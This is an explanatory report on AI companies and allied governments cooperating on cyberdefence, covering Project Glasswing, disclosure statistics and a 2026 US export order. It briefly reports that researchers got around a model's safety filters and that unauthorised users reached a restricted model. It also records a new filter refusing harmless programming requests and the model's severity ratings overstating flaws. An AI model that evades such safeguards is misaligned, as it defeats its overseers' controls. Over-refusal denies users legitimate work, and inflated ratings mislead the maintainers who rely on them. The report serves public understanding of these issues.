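# Cooperation between AI companies and allied governments on cyberdefence, model testing and technical standards

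## Who cooperates, and on what

Companies that build advanced AI models and the governments of allied countries share software that helps cyber defenders, test new models together and write common technical standards. They cooperate because the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, have become good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Most of the arrangements are voluntary. Most of the leading companies are American, so for all other governments, cooperation also involves access to foreign technology.

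Much of the present activity dates from spring 2026. In April Anthropic, an American AI company, announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic claimed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. According to *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a commentary from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, US agencies and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also had access by early June, and the European Union had been offered it. OpenAI had made a similar limited release. Most other governments and central banks had no access.

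### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit. Many begin as programming mistakes. For example, a program that fails to check the length of a user's input may let an attacker overwrite part of the computer's memory with their own instructions. People find such flaws by reading code or by feeding a program malformed input until it misbehaves. Turning a flaw into an exploit, a working method of breaking in, is a separate and often harder job. Until someone who could repair the software learns of the flaw, it is a zero-day vulnerability and has no patch.

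Well-meaning people who find a software flaw normally tell the maintainer in private, so that a fix is ready before the public learns of the problem. This is called coordinated disclosure. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) official description of how it handles reports, divides the process into five steps. CISA collects and validates a report, assesses the risk with the vendor, works with the vendor on a patch, and gives affected users time to install it. It publishes an advisory only after that, along with an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which gives each flaw a single shared identifier. If a vendor does not answer or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tried to make contact, whether or not a patch exists.

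The length of the secrecy period, or embargo, is a matter of judgement. Agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom addressed it in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide for software suppliers. They warned that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. Publication also creates risk, because an attacker can compare the patched program with the old version, work out what changed, and attack anyone who has not yet updated.

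AI models speed up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Meserole's testimony to a US House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), traces the change over two years. In summer 2024 an AI agent in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found and patched one flaw in the database SQLite. In spring 2025 researchers at Berkeley, using commercial models available at the time, found 15 zero-day vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and that summer Google's Big Sleep agent found roughly 20. The counts come from different teams with different tools, so they indicate a direction but not an exact rate. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore goes further in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), saying that frontier models can "reportedly" cut the time needed to find a flaw and engineer an exploit from months to hours.

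A software maker looking for holes in its own product and a criminal looking for a way in do the same work until one of them uses the result. The attacker then needs one working exploit and one target that has not updated, while the defender has to confirm the flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else, distribute it, and wait for every user to install it. If discovery gets faster and those later steps do not, attackers gain for as long as the mismatch lasts. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, argued that small operators in water, health care and local government are especially exposed, because many were never worth a skilled attacker's time and automation makes them worth attacking. The Forum is a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so his argument for giving defenders advanced AI tools also promotes its members' products, though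 government agencies with nothing to sell recommend much the same.

The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as long-hidden flaws come to light in quick succession. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the Australian Signals Directorate pointed to research in which cheap open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reproduced many of the discoveries demonstrated by Mythos. The directorate concluded that defenders can no longer safely assume hostile actors lag the frontier by many months. Reproducing a known finding is easier than making it, so this research doesn't prove that the cheap models are as capable as Mythos, but it does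 suggest that withholding a strong model delays attackers less than one might hope. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, thought the eventual effect of frontier AI could be positive if technology suppliers adopt the same tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

### What the Five Eyes agencies asked for

Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) published a joint statement subtitled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to exceed what industry was preparing for and to transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." In their description AI lowers the barriers for malicious actors and shortens the interval between the discovery of a flaw and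 its exploitation. They addressed boards and executives rather than technicians, and asked them for five practical steps:

1. Reduce the attack surface: limit unnecessary access and outside connections, and isolate systems that have no need to face the internet.
2. Patch faster, with particular attention to operational systems that have long update cycles.
3. Deal with legacy systems that no longer receive support.
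4. Strengthen identity and access controls, with strong authentication and regular reviews of who may do what.
5. Prepare for incidents in advance: test response plans, train teams, and assume that breaches will happen.

The agencies conceded that none of the five steps is new. Only the second helps organisations patch flaws before attackers exploit them. The other four limit what an intruder can reach when a patch is late or, as with unsupported software, will never come. The agencies also urged organisations to use AI to detect flaws earlier, watch for unusual behaviour and respond to incidents. The statement contains no measurements and does not commit governments or AI companies to providing the tools it recommends.

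### Four types of body

AI companies decide who may use their models and under which safeguards, and they can see much of what users attempt.

National cyber agencies defend government networks and advise everyone else. The NCSC says its threat assessments combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, a mix few companies could assemble. Of the six agencies whose heads signed the June statement, only CISA is outside a signals-intelligence service. The other five know a lot about attackers but cannot publish much of it.

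AI security institutes, which some countries call safety institutes, are newer than cyber agencies. They are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. The two that matter most in the cases below are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. Because institutes understand models and cyber agencies understand attackers, they need each other's expertise. For example, UK AISI and the NCSC have published joint advice on using frontier AI for defence.

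Companies, governments and other experts agree on technical documents through standards organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Governments often supply the first text. For instance, a NIST task group prepares "zero drafts" on AI testing and submits them to a standards process led by the private sector, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

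### Tools, tests and standards

When the partners share defensive tools, the company provides access to a model, usually limiting the model or its strongest cyber functions to approved users. These users have to show who they are and what they intend to protect. Others benefit only if these users pass on the flaws they find. Governments can add classified information about what hostile states are attacking, but only for recipients with the right clearance, which is harder to arrange across a border.

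Sharing vulnerability data is awkward because attackers can use unpatched flaws to break into systems. A company that reports a flaw to a government has to trust that the government's intelligence services will not exploit it. In the United States, agencies use the Vulnerability Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own use. CISA states that flaws reported through its disclosure programme do not go through that process.

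The number of reports is another difficulty. On 14 July 2026 the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run with volunteers from industry. President Trump had ordered it in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. The system collects reports of flaws found by AI tools, checks them, removes duplicates and passes the valid ones into CISA's existing disclosure process (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered such promises overblown, but thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Its legal footing was also uncertain at the launch, because the main US protections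 for companies that share such information then ran only to 30 September 2026 (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). Meserole had told Congress in June that companies also need clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets them share, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public.

Joint testing also requires access to the model, preferably before release, but to examine it rather than use it. Governments contribute testers, test methods and equipment such as cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. They may also contribute classified information. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified benchmarking process to identify the relevant models and for voluntary government access to them before release, but rules out mandatory licensing. A company that agrees lets outsiders examine an unfinished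 product early, and in return learns things about its model that only people with intelligence on real attackers could tell it.

Institutes in different countries can also test models together, which requires them to share methods. They do this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which until December 2025 called itself a network of AI safety institutes. In 2026 the members completed a first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, covering how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and log a test. In a contribution to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method, but with "selective disclosure" that withholds cyber datasets and successful techniques for defeating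 safeguards. Published attack material could help attackers, and published test questions could end up in the next model's training data, which would make its score much less meaningful. Withholding this material may leave one institute unable to repeat another's cyber test, even if it knows exactly how the test was run.

Of the three areas of cooperation, work on common technical standards requires sharing the least secret information. A technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets requirements or test methods others can apply and check. The joint disclosure guide of July 2026, for example, cites ISO/IEC 29147, a 2018 international standard on disclosing vulnerabilities. Companies contribute engineers' time to this work and describe how they operate in practice, and governments contribute drafts and test methods.

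Governments that agree on good practice can still impose different legal duties. The guide recommends that every supplier publish a policy telling researchers how to report flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to have such a policy, whereas the US directive the guide mentions binds only civilian federal agencies. A company that follows the same standard in both jurisdictions may have to prove it twice, unless the EU and the US agree to accept each other's tests or certificates (mutual recognition).

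### Which allies

"Allied countries" is not the name of any one group. Five bodies recur in the cases below, and their memberships overlap only in part.

| Countries | Five Eyes | NATO | G7 | EU | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, United Kingdom, United States | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Australia | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| New Zealand | yes | no | no | no | no |
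| France | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Germany, Italy | no | yes | yes | yes | through the EU |
| Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden | no | yes | no | yes | through the EU |
| Austria, Cyprus, Ireland, Malta | no | no | no | yes | through the EU |
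| Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Türkiye | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Japan | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | no | no | no | no | yes |

No country belongs to all five groups, because Five Eyes and the European Union have no member in common. An arrangement that depends on Five Eyes intelligence channels leaves out the EU, including France and Germany. EU laws apply to American and British companies that sell in the EU, but place no duties on their governments. Japan, South Korea and Australia are not in NATO. New Zealand signed the June statement but has no seat in the International Network. Singapore and Kenya have seats there but belong to none of the other four groups.

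The groups also have different purposes. Five Eyes agencies exchange threat intelligence and issue joint guidance, NATO organises collective defence, the G7 coordinates policy among large economies, and the EU can make binding law. The International Network, which the UK has coordinated since December 2025, works on measurement science. Chatham House proposed strengthening it for crisis response, but noted that its members did not design it for political action. Members also bring national interests to its discussions. NIST (2026), for example, wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

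Governments therefore tend to choose partners for each task. The four countries that wrote the July disclosure guide do not match any row or column of the table. Japan is outside Five Eyes and NATO, the Netherlands is outside Five Eyes and the G7, and Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which had signed the Five Eyes statement three weeks earlier, did not help write the guide.

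## Project Glasswing: a restricted model for defenders

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to repair important software before attackers obtained a similar model. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model had already found included a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

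### Who chose the participants

Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists the twelve partners as Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic selected the 40 or more unnamed organisations for access because they build or maintain critical software infrastructure. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme.

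The choice of participants favoured organisations whose code many others run. When Microsoft repairs Windows or the Linux Foundation's projects repair a widely used component, hospitals and water companies that have never used the model also benefit if they install the update.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose them based on how much damage a successful attack on their code could do. For most participants, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included organisations in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government,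 among others, for several weeks before the expansion.

Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a Financial Times report, based on a person familiar with the matter, that they came from countries including Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland, seven EU members (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) and four Five Eyes members (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). The Financial Times also reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

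These reports contain little information about governments. A German power company's access does not extend to the German government. The list also does not match any existing alliance. It includes Switzerland and India, for instance, which are not members of Five Eyes, NATO, the G7, the EU or the International Network.

### What participants may do, and what they report back

Participants use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected them to scan source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure individual devices and carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks on their own systems). The model also helped staff at one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

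Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short fragment of text). The current version costs less, at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company also donated $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million going to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

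The reporting obligations are loose. Partners were to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. Around that time it also allowed partners to share findings more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

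On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, which differ in how much cyber work the company's automatic filters let through. Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier.

| Tier | Who may apply | What the tier allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, analysing and confirming vulnerabilities |
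| Red Team Access | Organisations only, such as government red teams and security-testing firms | The same, plus authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks |
| Specialized Access | A small group of organisations with authority to test high-risk systems | Testing power grids, flight systems, telecom networks, interbank transfers and government networks, with the fewest filters |

The filters greatly reduce the number of attacks the model completes. Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 5.5 model ten multistage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no special access. Under Defense Access, the filters interrupted 46 attempts and the other 4 succeeded. Under Red Team Access, the filters interrupted none,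 and the model completed 34.

### From a model's output to a patch

A company that finds a flaw in its own product can check it and repair it internally. Open-source software is different because Anthropic does much of the scanning but somebody else, often a volunteer, has to make the repair. For this work the company uses a version of coordinated disclosure:

1. Claude scans the code and produces candidates. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet, according to the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).
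2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and rates its severity.
3. The firm or Anthropic checks whether a fix already exists, writes a report and sends it privately to the maintainer, with a suggested patch where one is available.
4. The maintainer decides whether to accept the finding, then writes and releases a patch.
5. Anthropic publishes the full technical details, generally 45 days after the patch.

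Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) normally gives a maintainer 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw. CISA may publish after 45 days if a vendor does not respond. Anthropic allows 14 extra days if a fix is on its way, and shortens the deadline to 7 days for a critical flaw that attackers are already using. If a maintainer does not answer within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the deadline expires. It also promises to agree a sustainable pace with a project before sending large numbers of reports.

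Outsiders cannot inspect a flaw while it is secret, so Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a code computed from its full text. Anyone who has the text can recompute the hash, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. Once the details are public, readers can check that they match the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it posted the hash, but does not show whether the flaw was serious.

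Of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by 2 November, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without an independent check, according to the public dashboard for its open-source work (Anthropic, 2026). Its disclosure policy, however, says that a human researcher has generally confirmed every finding it sends. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that the unchecked reports may contain false positives.

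### What the programme has found

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in an update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The content-delivery company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

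By October the partners' total for April to July had reached at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's own open-source scanning had added 5,500. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because the data came from a survey of a limited number of partners. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) put the number of partners surveyed at 33. With about 200 participants, multiplying by five or six assumes that the organisations that did not supply figures found as much as those that did. That may be too generous, since the heaviest users probably have the most to report.

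The open-source figures are easier to examine because Anthropic counts findings at each stage. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the disclosure counts from May, which allows a comparison.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
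| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. The confirmed candidates include duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not reach the faulty code. The share that needs a patch is therefore lower.

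Claude's severity ratings are more doubtful. In September Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). If the maintainers are right, Claude's ratings overstate how many dangerous flaws it has found. In May the outside firms and Anthropic's staff had also confirmed the severity of only 62.4% of a set of findings that Claude rated high or critical.

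VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much lower figure of 217 fixes, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated it for a wider audience. The lower figure comes from Anthropic's ledger, which lists individual findings, while the total of 629 comes from the dashboard. The two also differed in September, when the ledger had 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. Anthropic reveals a finding's details only after its disclosure window closes, which may explain some of the difference, but it has not reconciled the two numbers.

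Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own. VulnCheck also took the roughly 1,670 duplicates it counted as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but the definition doesn't support that reading. Garrity noted in September that maintainers had already patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for the concern.

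### Is patching the bottleneck?

In May, Anthropic said that progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them. Verifying, disclosing and patching are separate jobs, and the dashboard shows where findings pile up.

Most candidates have not reached a maintainer. By November, the outside firms had reviewed about one in six, and Anthropic had sent a further 3,225 without review, which left roughly three-quarters waiting. Of the 6,009 findings that the firms confirmed, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by the reviewed route. The remainder includes duplicates, but Anthropic says that many real bugs are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them, and it describes human review as the rate-limiting step. The delay for these unreported bugs comes before patching, since nobody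 has yet told the maintainers about them.

Patching is also slow once reports arrive. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said that most of the 90-day window remained and that it was probably missing some unannounced patches. It also conceded that it was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

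The 90-day window no longer explains the shortfall. It had closed by 20 August for everything reported by 22 May, yet the 629 patches known in November would cover less than 40% of those reports even if none were for later ones. Known patches rose by about 100 a month throughout, from 97 in May to 421 by early September and 629 in November, while Anthropic's total of reports grew by about 650 a month.

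Some of these reports will never lead to a patch because the maintainer disagrees with them. The volunteers behind curl, a tool that transfers data between computers, had received 34 published reports through a scanning service that Anthropic launched in October. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess the other 9, according to VulnCheck. Rejecting a report still takes time. This is one project's experience, and the service leaves checking to the maintainers, so it doesn't contradict the 94.2% figure for findings that the firms reviewed. It suggests that sending reports without human review moves the work to the maintainers, who have even less time for it.

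Organisations that own their code can move faster. Mozilla had fixed all 271 of its flaws by the May update. Business customers using Claude Security, a scanning product built on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to these customers fixing their own code, without having to go through a volunteer. Ownership doesn't solve the problem by itself, though. Punto Informatico reported just over 9,300 patches by October for the combined total of about 134,500 vulnerabilities, or about 7 for every 100. One patch can close several flaws and many minor ones can wait, so the real gap is smaller than this ratio suggests. But even if every patch had fixed a different high or critical flaw, more than two-thirds of the 33,000 flaws in those categories would still be open.

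Anthropic is therefore broadly right that finding flaws is no longer the slow part. But checking and reporting delay more findings than repair does, so "patching" is too narrow a name for the slow part. None of the figures cover the last step, in which users install the update, and Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed.

### The argument over a head start

The case for restricted access is that defenders need a head start. Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, so attackers would gain an advantage if both sides got the model on the same day. If defenders get it first, they can remove the flaws it finds most easily from the code that most people share. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes the approach as unusually well suited to cybersecurity, because AI that finds flaws is almost as useful for fixing them as for exploiting them. Restricted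 access would be less useful against a danger that has no equivalent of a patch.

Neither side expects the lead to last. In June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. Some competitors seem to have been closer than that. According to VulnCheck, AISLE, another group that looks for vulnerabilities, found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic reported it. By November Anthropic's own benchmark table put OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on a test of multistage cyber operations and Mythos 5.1 at 61.7%, although each company ran its own set of tasks. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. UK AISI's tests are evidence against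 his first claim, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges.

Supporters reply that a short lead is still worth having and that the deadline is a reason to hurry. That argument is convincing for companies such as Mozilla, but much less so for open source. In November, about 4,460 reported findings had no known patch. Even if half of them never needed one, maintainers working at 100 patches a month would take almost two years to clear the rest, and new reports would keep arriving.

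VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, found evidence that attackers had exploited 2 of them, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. The low number is consistent with that view, but it is also consistent with the programme working, because coordinated disclosure aims to get flaws repaired before anyone attacks them.

#### Leaks

Restricting a model helps only if unauthorised users can't reach it. Bloomberg reported that a small group of them gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the launch, through a company that supplied services to Anthropic. The group did not use it for hacking, and Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems, according to The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns*. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) recounts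 that Anthropic had accidentally published a draft announcement of the model about two weeks before the launch. Each additional participant adds staff accounts and suppliers that an intruder could exploit.

Anthropic has responded by tightening controls on participants and giving most other defenders the model's results instead of the model itself. By default, it stores what Mythos users type and receive for 30 days to look for misuse, though some vetted customers may keep an exemption. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a user can steer the model directly. Security products that run Mythos in the background reduce this risk because their customers receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot ask for an exploit.

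Since June, Anthropic has also sold a public version, Claude Fable, with filters meant to block dangerous cyber requests. The latest versions of Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Keeping secret who holds the model therefore protects less than it did in April, and much of the protection now depends on whether the filters withstand attempts to get around them.

#### Small maintainers

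Large companies were the first to benefit, although schools, hospitals and utilities often run old systems and cannot afford strong defences. Just Security expects many of these institutions to move to cloud services run by the few companies that have advanced models. This would make them safer but more dependent on those companies.

Anthropic responded in August by setting up a $35 million fund for groups that help secure open-source software, and it offered up to $15 million to US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. It has also formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort through bug reports. However, the $35 million fund consists of credits for using Claude, as did the $100 million in April. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, which saves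 some work, but a volunteer still has to check that the patch is correct and will not break anything. The $4 million in cash from the launch is closer to what these projects lack, but it is a small part of the total. The programme for local governments does not help towns or hospitals outside the United States.

#### Who decides which countries to protect

Before the June expansion, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI was vetting users for its own less restricted model in much the same way. Both companies earn money from the access they grant, so their judgement about who needs protection is tied to their business. According to Just Security, European governments complained that a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

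The newcomers come from more than 15 countries, which answers part of the complaint. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from the public and private sectors might eventually be the best home for such work. Since then, the US government has gained a larger say. In the spring, the administration reportedly resisted a plan to add 70 organisations. In May, Anthropic said it would work with "US and allied governments" on the expansion, but under the October rules it reviews applicants for the top tier with the US government alone. A Japanese power company that wanted to test its grid with the fewest restrictions would therefore depend on decisions by Anthropic and the US government, whatever the Japanese government thought of the request.

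Foreign participants had already seen the risks of this dependence. On 12 June, ten days after the expansion, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported.

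## The US order that cut off foreign users in June 2026

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. By then, G7 leaders had discussed how allies might keep access to American models, and European governments had a new argument for building their own.

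### From the letter to the re-release

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the filtered version for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version for Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before launch and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

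Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. His stated reason for the order was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The government had just learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the finding narrow and objected that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. But the company complied, and its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

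The order came soon after Glasswing's expansion abroad and deprived allies of some of their cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents might be sending requests to Fable in the background. A company in Toronto or Munich that had never signed up with Anthropic could therefore lose a function in software it had bought from another supplier.

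On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again and exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list contained more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). A Canadian engineer at an approved American firm could use the model again, while a Canadian power company remained cut off. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

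The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Lutnick's letter both date the approval of Mythos's limited return to 26 June, though some accounts date the return to 30 June.

| Period in 2026 | Who had access to Mythos 5 | Who had access to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Trusted Glasswing partners | The general public |
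| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff | No customers |
| From 1 July | Approved US organisations, with most foreign partners still waiting | The general public |

Anthropic made concessions to get the controls lifted. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It promised US officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. According to DW, Lutnick's conditions included a commitment to actively look for and address security problems. Anthropic hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination, but it made all four promises to the US government.

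### Which law the department used

Lutnick did not publish his letter, and outsiders had to guess at its legal basis for several days before Bloomberg printed the text on 16 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the letter's central sentence, which required a licence to supply the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

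Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department normally publishes rules that apply to every exporter, but it can also tell a single company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. It has often done this to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, and public restrictions have often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department had never before used such a letter to cut off every foreigner in the world.

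Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
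2. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, lets the department demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, China and Russia among them.

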